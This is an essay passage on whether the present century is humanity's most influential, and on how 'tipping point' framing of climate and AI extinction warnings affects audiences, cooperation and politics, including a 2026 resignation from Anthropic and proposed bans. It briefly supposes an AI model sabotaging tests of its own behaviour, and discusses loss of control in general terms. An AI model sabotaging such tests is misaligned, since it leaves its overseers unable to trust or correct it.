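Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC, urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". John Adams, later the second American president, thought the institutions Americans were creating would last in some form for thousands of years. He wrote that if they began badly, they could return to the right path only by accident.

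MacAskill's 2019 essay adds other periods when people might have had good reason to think that everything depended on them: the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. He uses this record to limit how strong the present evidence can be. Suppose that people in the most influential century would certainly see signs of its importance, and that 1% of other centuries show equally convincing signs. Seeing such signs today would then multiply the odds that this is the most influential century by only 100, raising a prior probability of 1 in 100,000 to about 0.1%.

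This is a good reason to distrust the feeling of living at a decisive moment. It also counts against alarm about new technology in general, since people once exaggerated the dangers of trains and bicycles. But Li Si and Adams were right that their choices would matter for a long time, even if they didn't live at the most influential time of all. The Qin dynasty collapsed soon after unifying China, but later rulers kept returning to the idea of a single empire for two thousand years, and the American constitution is still in force.

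The record is weaker evidence against specific claims about extinction. Before 1945, no generation had weapons that made human extinction seem a serious possibility, and none had machines that could do scientific research. A fair comparison would count only earlier periods with similar evidence, and there are hardly any. Nobody would be alive to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so all such predictions in the record would have failed even if the risk had been high. This reasoning doesn't apply to failed predictions of lesser disasters, which many people would have survived.

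### Do early centuries deserve a higher prior?

Ord objected to MacAskill's prior in the comments on the 2019 essay, arguing that early centuries should get a higher prior than later ones. Extinction can happen only once, and if it happens early, the later centuries never exist. Any event that permanently fixes humanity's future can also happen only once, and it leaves later people much less to decide.

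A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the result can depend on when the count starts. If something hasn't happened in *n* periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) in the next one. Humans have existed for at least 2,000 centuries without going extinct or permanently fixing their future, so the chance of such an event this century would be about 1 in 2,000. Raising that to 10% would take evidence of about 220 to 1. If the count starts with farming, about 100 centuries ago, the chance is about 1 in 100, and evidence of 11 to 1 would be enough.

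Ord proposed a closely related rule. In his chapter, MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on where the count begins, as the two examples show, and that Ord's prior would have predicted that the most influential people very likely lived in the past. These are real problems with any exact figure, but they don't show that every century should have the same prior. MacAskill agrees that people at earlier times are more likely to be influential, but he thinks the reasons for this should be treated as evidence rather than built into the prior.

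Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, raises an objection that matters more for AI. MacAskill's version of the claim is that people today are among the most influential of a vast number who will ever live. This can be true only if humanity survives, so if we knew it was true, we wouldn't need to worry about extinction this century. But Parfit called this period decisive because humanity might *not* survive it.

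Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that 10,000 centuries remain, counting this one. If this is the last century, it is certain to be the most influential of those that remain. The prior is therefore

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10%

A 10% chance of extinction is enough to make the prior about 10%, however long the future might otherwise be. A person has to estimate the risk of extinction before working out the prior, so they can't use the prior to show that the risk is low.

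MacAskill argues that anyone who finds it hard to believe they are among the most influential people ever must reject Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account of superintelligence. That conclusion seems hasty. An account that makes the present so special deserves extra scrutiny, but evidence about what AI can do, what goals it has and whether people can control it bears on the risk much more directly than the number of centuries does.

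### Acting now or saving for later

MacAskill also argues, without relying on priors, that people's influence has grown over time because their knowledge has. A well-educated European in 1600 might have believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, and would have had little idea how to help people in the distant future. That person would have done better to leave money for people today to use. People today are probably ignorant in ways they can't see, so they may also do better to leave money to later generations. Money invested at a 5% return after inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years.

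Mogensen replies that this argument makes the present more influential than every earlier period. That should also seem a suspicious coincidence by MacAskill's own reasoning about priors.

A donor deciding whether to save only needs to compare the centuries the money can reach. It can't go to the past, and it probably can't get safely to people a million years from now. If savings might last 1,000 years, the donor compares this century with only the next nine, so the prior that this one is the most influential is 10%. MacAskill still doubts that people today are more influential than people over the next few centuries, who will know more and may have just as many opportunities.

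But those people can inherit the money only if they exist, so a serious risk of extinction in the coming decades is a strong reason to spend some of it now. Despite his doubts about the hinge of history, MacAskill thought in 2019 that even a 0.1% chance that we are living at the most influential time might justify spending significant resources as if we were.

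## How the tipping-point framing affects audiences and politics

People who call the present a tipping point usually hope to make others act before it is too late. Most of the evidence on whether this works comes from studies of messages about climate change. No published experiment appears to have tested the words "tipping point" in a message about AI.

### Tipping points in climate messages

In *Missing the (tipping) point* (2024), Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues asked 851 adults in Norway how concerned they were about climate change. About half then read a short text about tipping points, explaining that parts of the climate could change abruptly and irreversibly and set off changes elsewhere. The others read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Everyone then answered the question again.

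The tipping-point text raised average concern by 0.09 points on a five-point scale, and the general text didn't change it. Afterwards, the tipping-point group was more concerned by 0.14 standard deviations, which means a randomly chosen reader from that group would be more concerned than one from the other group only about 54% of the time. This gap overstates the text's effect, because nearly half of it existed before anyone had read anything.

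Only 13% of these people could give a correct example of a climate tipping point or describe one of its features beforehand. Of the 153 who tried, 46 mentioned that the change is hard to reverse and 18 mentioned feedback. Listeners may therefore hear only "it's too late" when a speaker means that feedback has begun.

Nadeau and colleagues compare their result with an earlier German online experiment that found no effect on worry. Some of its 381 participants read that warming would continue steadily, others read that it would speed up abruptly past certain thresholds, and others read nothing. Those who read about thresholds thought abrupt change was more likely, but they didn't rate climate change as riskier or less controllable than the others did, or feel less able to do something about it. People who read either forecast offered environmental groups about €7 more of a possible €50 prize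 than people who read nothing. A definite forecast may have encouraged them to give, but including a tipping point made no difference.

Many participants in the German experiment were already very worried, which left little room for a message to worry them more. The experiment also involved only a few minutes of reading, so it can't show the effect of years of headlines.

In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) want scientists to use the phrase much less because they think it lumps together very different processes. The loss of an ice sheet, for example, is irreversible but takes centuries. They also think fear attracts attention without leading to action. Democracies tend to change policy after an event, such as a flood, that everyone recognises as a crisis, but nobody will notice when an ice sheet passes the point of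 no return.

Tim Lenton, who did much to establish the idea in climate science, disagrees. In Mother Jones' *Why Describing Climate Shifts as “Tipping Points” May Backfire*, he replies that tipping points are real and that, in his experience, the phrase helps people understand the risks. The two experiments don't strongly support either side. They found that the framing added little or no concern, and the German one, which tested for helplessness, didn't find any.

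These results may understate how much the phrase could influence views on AI. Most Norwegians had heard about climate change for decades and had settled opinions about it, whereas many people are only starting to think about extinction from AI. On the other hand, climate scientists can point to ice cores and ocean measurements, and nobody has comparable evidence for a threshold in AI.

### Cooperating to avoid a threshold

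Even a message that worries people may not get rivals to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with a game for 500 students in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Each player received €0.05 for every chip in the pool, but lost €15 if the pool fell short of a threshold.

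When the threshold was 150 chips, the group could reach it if everyone put in ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. This would cost each person €6, which is much better than losing €15. The researchers then made the threshold uncertain for some groups but kept its average at 150.

Suppose a group is on course to reach the top of the possible range, and one player considers withholding an expensive chip. The player would save €1 and lose €0.05 from the pool, for a gain of €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, the missing chip adds a one-in-ten chance of losing €15, which costs €1.50 on average, so it pays to contribute. If the range is 140 to 160, the missing chip adds only a one-in-twenty chance, which costs €0.75, so it pays to withhold. Cooperation should fail once the range is wider than

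15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

| Threshold | Average loss from withholding one chip | What happened to the ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 | Eight reached it |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | Four were certain to reach it, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None reached it |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None reached it |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | One had a 7% chance, and the rest had none |

Pledges also became less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% of them contributed at least as much as they had pledged, compared with only 18% when the range of possible thresholds was widest.

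In real life, people may learn more as they approach a threshold. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a similar game over ten rounds. Halfway through, some groups received a warning that narrowed down where the threshold was. A warning accurate to within 10% helped them cooperate, though not reliably, while one accurate to within 30% didn't help. The researchers also cite evidence that people contribute more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none, so a vague warning isn't necessarily useless.

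The uncertainty is far greater for AI than in any of these games, because there may be no threshold at all. If the games are any guide, telling rival companies that a tipping point is near won't be enough to make them hold back.

The real situation is also harder because AI companies disagree about whether superintelligence would be a disaster, and some hope to profit enormously from building it first. The students all knew that missing the threshold would hurt them. But they had no way to enforce their promises, while a treaty can include penalties. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. An AI treaty with similar penalties could work even if nobody located a threshold. The handful of leading AI companies should also be easier to monitor than every country's emissions.

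### Experiments on extinction warnings

Researchers have tested how warnings of extinction from AI affect people, though without using the phrase "tipping point". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

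The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the increases were fairly small, at 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People in every group still thought present harms such as misinformation and job losses were more likely than a catastrophe.

In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats did seem distracted from present harms, rating their impact 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the larger third experiment found no such drop. The experiments therefore give little support to critics who say that talk of extinction makes the public forget about present harms. The critics could still be right about legislators, who have limited time and whom the experiments didn't study.

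*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* complains that Hoes announced her findings with the dismissive phrase "sci-fi doom", but adds that any bias this might reveal would have worked against what she found.

The Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares presented the case that AI could cause human extinction, had a stronger effect on newcomers. Kestin and Soares report that of the 15 people who knew only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. This group's average estimate rose by 12 percentage points, compared with three points among the 32 people who already knew a great deal. The share of the audience who felt very or completely confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%.

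There was no control group, so nobody knows how much of this came from Soares's arguments and how much from sitting in a room full of worried people. The survey also took place immediately afterwards, when some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. Even so, it suggests that a long discussion can sway undecided people. Many of those who read about Jacob Coxon six months later were presumably undecided too.

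### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. He had previously worked at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Former employees had said similar things before, but this time current employees agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* also quotes Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks, who wrote that employees' concern generally increased with seniority.

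Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, also supported the warning. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. According to Axios, he added that "most people could die" if that happened. The headline called this extinction, although he did not say that everyone could die.

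*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with earlier ones. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. Leike was a much more senior researcher than Coxon, so credentials don't explain the difference.

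Lichtenberg's main explanation is that Americans had turned against the AI industry for other reasons. In a recent poll, 64% said building data centres rapidly wasn't a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view only in February and March, about when Sharma resigned. People who already disliked the industry had a reason to share Coxon's post, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

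His other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more believable the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his being right.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Some people suspected that the warning was an advertisement, because a product that might end the world would have to be powerful.

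Coxon denied this in his post, and his finances support the denial. He told Axios' *Scoop* that Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares until they have stayed six months, and he left two months short of that. He still had shares in OpenAI, which might gain from excitement about AI, but someone trying to profit from Anthropic's sale would surely have waited two months.

That evidence clears only Coxon, because Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company. But telling investors that the company didn't know how to control its future product would be an odd way to advertise. Yudkowsky had also given the same warning long before there were any shares to sell, and Hinton gave it after leaving a company so that he could speak freely.

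Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, make a better version of the charge, which doesn't depend on anyone lying. They argue that a warning about AI's power raises the value of the companies that control it, whatever the speaker intends. A sincere warning could have that effect, but it is hard to say whether this one did, because a threat of prohibition ought to lower a company's value, and politicians were soon making such threats.

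### The political response

According to Lichtenberg, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. None of the earlier resignations had drawn such a quick response from both main American parties.

It is harder to show that the episode changed any laws. Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation before Coxon resigned. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that month, but it has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence and AI systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

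In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This seems a more promising target than "superintelligence", because inspectors could look for it before anyone has built a superintelligence. It is also the feedback that would make AI progress a tipping point, if anything would. But leading companies already use AI for a large share of their research, so legislators would have to decide how much to allow.

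In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction that Anthropic's head signed, published a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of AI doom, so signing the new statement doesn't show that someone expects extinction. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

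Anthropic's employees may have hoped that candour would make the company look responsible, but it partly backfired. Their warnings gave critics reason to ask why the employees kept developing AI.

Newport still doubts that superintelligence is coming, and he calls the employees' rhetoric "deranged". But he thinks companies should stop building agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision, and he suggests that Congress might have to step in. So the warning pushed at least one sceptic towards regulation without persuading him that extinction was likely.

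Newport also claims that the companies could drop these agents with almost no loss of revenue. That may be true of agents with hacking tools, but companies increasingly rely on other long-running agents for programming and research, so it would be difficult to decide which agents to drop.

### Urgency and fatalism

Supporters of urgent language can reasonably say that calmer language was tried for years. Researchers published careful estimates and signed measured statements, but most voters never heard of them. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience in a few days. If the danger is real and near, reaching that many people is a large benefit, even if most of them soon forgot the post.

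But Kopp and his colleagues worry that talk of tipping points encourages "doomism", the belief that disaster is inevitable. They cite a British survey in which people were more doubtful that society could respond to climate tipping points than to climate change in general. They present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test, and the German experiment found no sign of it.

Readers' comments on Newport's essay suggest that the same warning can discourage one person and mobilise another. One reader wrote that there was "no way out of this one", while another wanted to organise something like the parents' campaigns against smartphones for children. A few comments can't show which reaction is more common, but it probably helps to tell people what they can do.

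The choice of words may matter, because many of the Norwegians who knew the phrase "tipping point" associated it with irreversibility. The sentence "Companies are about to let AI run its own research, and Congress could stop them" is just as urgent but doesn't suggest that it is too late.

### When a deadline passes

Kopp and his colleagues think talk of tipping points could also damage scientists' credibility. Many people believe that 1.5°C of warming is a tipping point, although governments chose it as a target and the real thresholds are very uncertain. One review put the threshold for the collapse of a major Atlantic current anywhere between 1.4°C and 8°C. If the world passes 1.5°C and nothing dramatic happens, people may conclude that scientists were wrong about everything.

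AI warnings are especially likely to look like false alarms, even when they are correct. Suppose Hubinger's estimate is exactly 10%, and that he is right. There is then a 90% chance that people will still be alive in September 2036 and will remember him as having said that AI would kill them. If people heard three such warnings about independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, there would be a 73% chance that none of the disasters happened.

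Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, but a reader who remembers only the date will think he was wrong if humanity survives to 2030. This is a reason to repeat the probability along with the date, but not a reason to keep quiet about a 10% risk.

Scientists can also warn about things that people will be able to check. Kopp and his colleagues say that tipping points are useful in government only if officials specify what they would do if they learned one was close. An AI company could likewise announce that it would stop training if a model began to sabotage tests of its behaviour. People could then judge the company by whether it kept its word, even if no disaster followed.

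### Who gets to speak for the danger

Luccioni and LaCroix describe fear of AI as a "moral panic", in which public outrage far exceeds the actual harm. Authorities in a moral panic typically condemn a marginal group such as drug users, but here, they argue, the AI industry's leaders stir up fear of their own products. This gives the leaders more authority, because an unprecedented danger seems to require their expertise. Questions about who should get the electricity, jobs and profits then start to look like engineering problems, when voters ought to decide them.

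Their label assumes the point in dispute. Outrage about extinction exceeds the harm so far, but the same would be true of any extinction warning, because it has to come before the harm for anyone to hear it. They also overstate the role of company leaders. Yudkowsky, Soares, Hinton and Bengio don't run any of the leading AI companies, and the most famous warning of 2026 came from someone who had just quit one.

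They are right that employees of AI companies have unusual authority. When Marks says that senior colleagues are more worried, outsiders can't see what those colleagues have seen, so they have to trust him or dismiss him. But the public didn't leave the matter to Anthropic in September. Politicians proposed bans and treaties, and the November statement attacked the company by name. Warnings can strengthen the industry's authority if the remedy is licences that only large companies can afford, which Luccioni and LaCroix also fear, but warnings are less likely to have that effect if the remedy is a ban.

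Luccioni and LaCroix also object that "AI" doesn't name a single thing. The word covers chatbots, spam filters, data centres and machines that don't exist yet, so a statement about "AI" may be true of one and false of the others. "AI is at a tipping point" has this problem, and "tipping point" is vague as well.

*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) points out that speakers can benefit from words that have both a narrow technical meaning and a broad popular one. Its examples include "hallucination" and "reasoning", but "tipping point" could work the same way. A speaker can alarm an audience by suggesting that something irreversible has begun and then, when a critic asks for evidence, explain that the phrase only meant that a lot is changing. This can mislead people even if the speaker doesn't do it deliberately.

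### Urgency as a reason to race

Luccioni and LaCroix also observe that the executives who warn about AI ask for money, energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. Coxon noticed a similar concern with rivals inside Anthropic. He said that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with them, but that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead.

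In the climate games, nobody could win by crossing the threshold, but people who think of AI as a race often believe that the first to build superintelligence could shape the whole future. If they also believe the decisive moment is close, they have a reason to hurry.

Suppose two companies each think that their own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that their rival's would have a 20% chance. If both are convinced that somebody will build one soon, each can conclude that it would make the world safer by building it first. So both speed up and cut back on testing. If that raises the risk to 30% whoever wins, both have helped create a risk higher than the 20% they were trying to prevent.

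Each company's reasoning depends on the belief that somebody will build superintelligence soon whatever the company does. "Tipping point" can reinforce that belief by making the change sound unstoppable. An agreement binding both companies would undermine that belief, because neither could then say that its rival would go ahead anyway. A warning about AI is therefore much less likely to encourage a race if it comes with a proposal for stopping everyone at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares's does.
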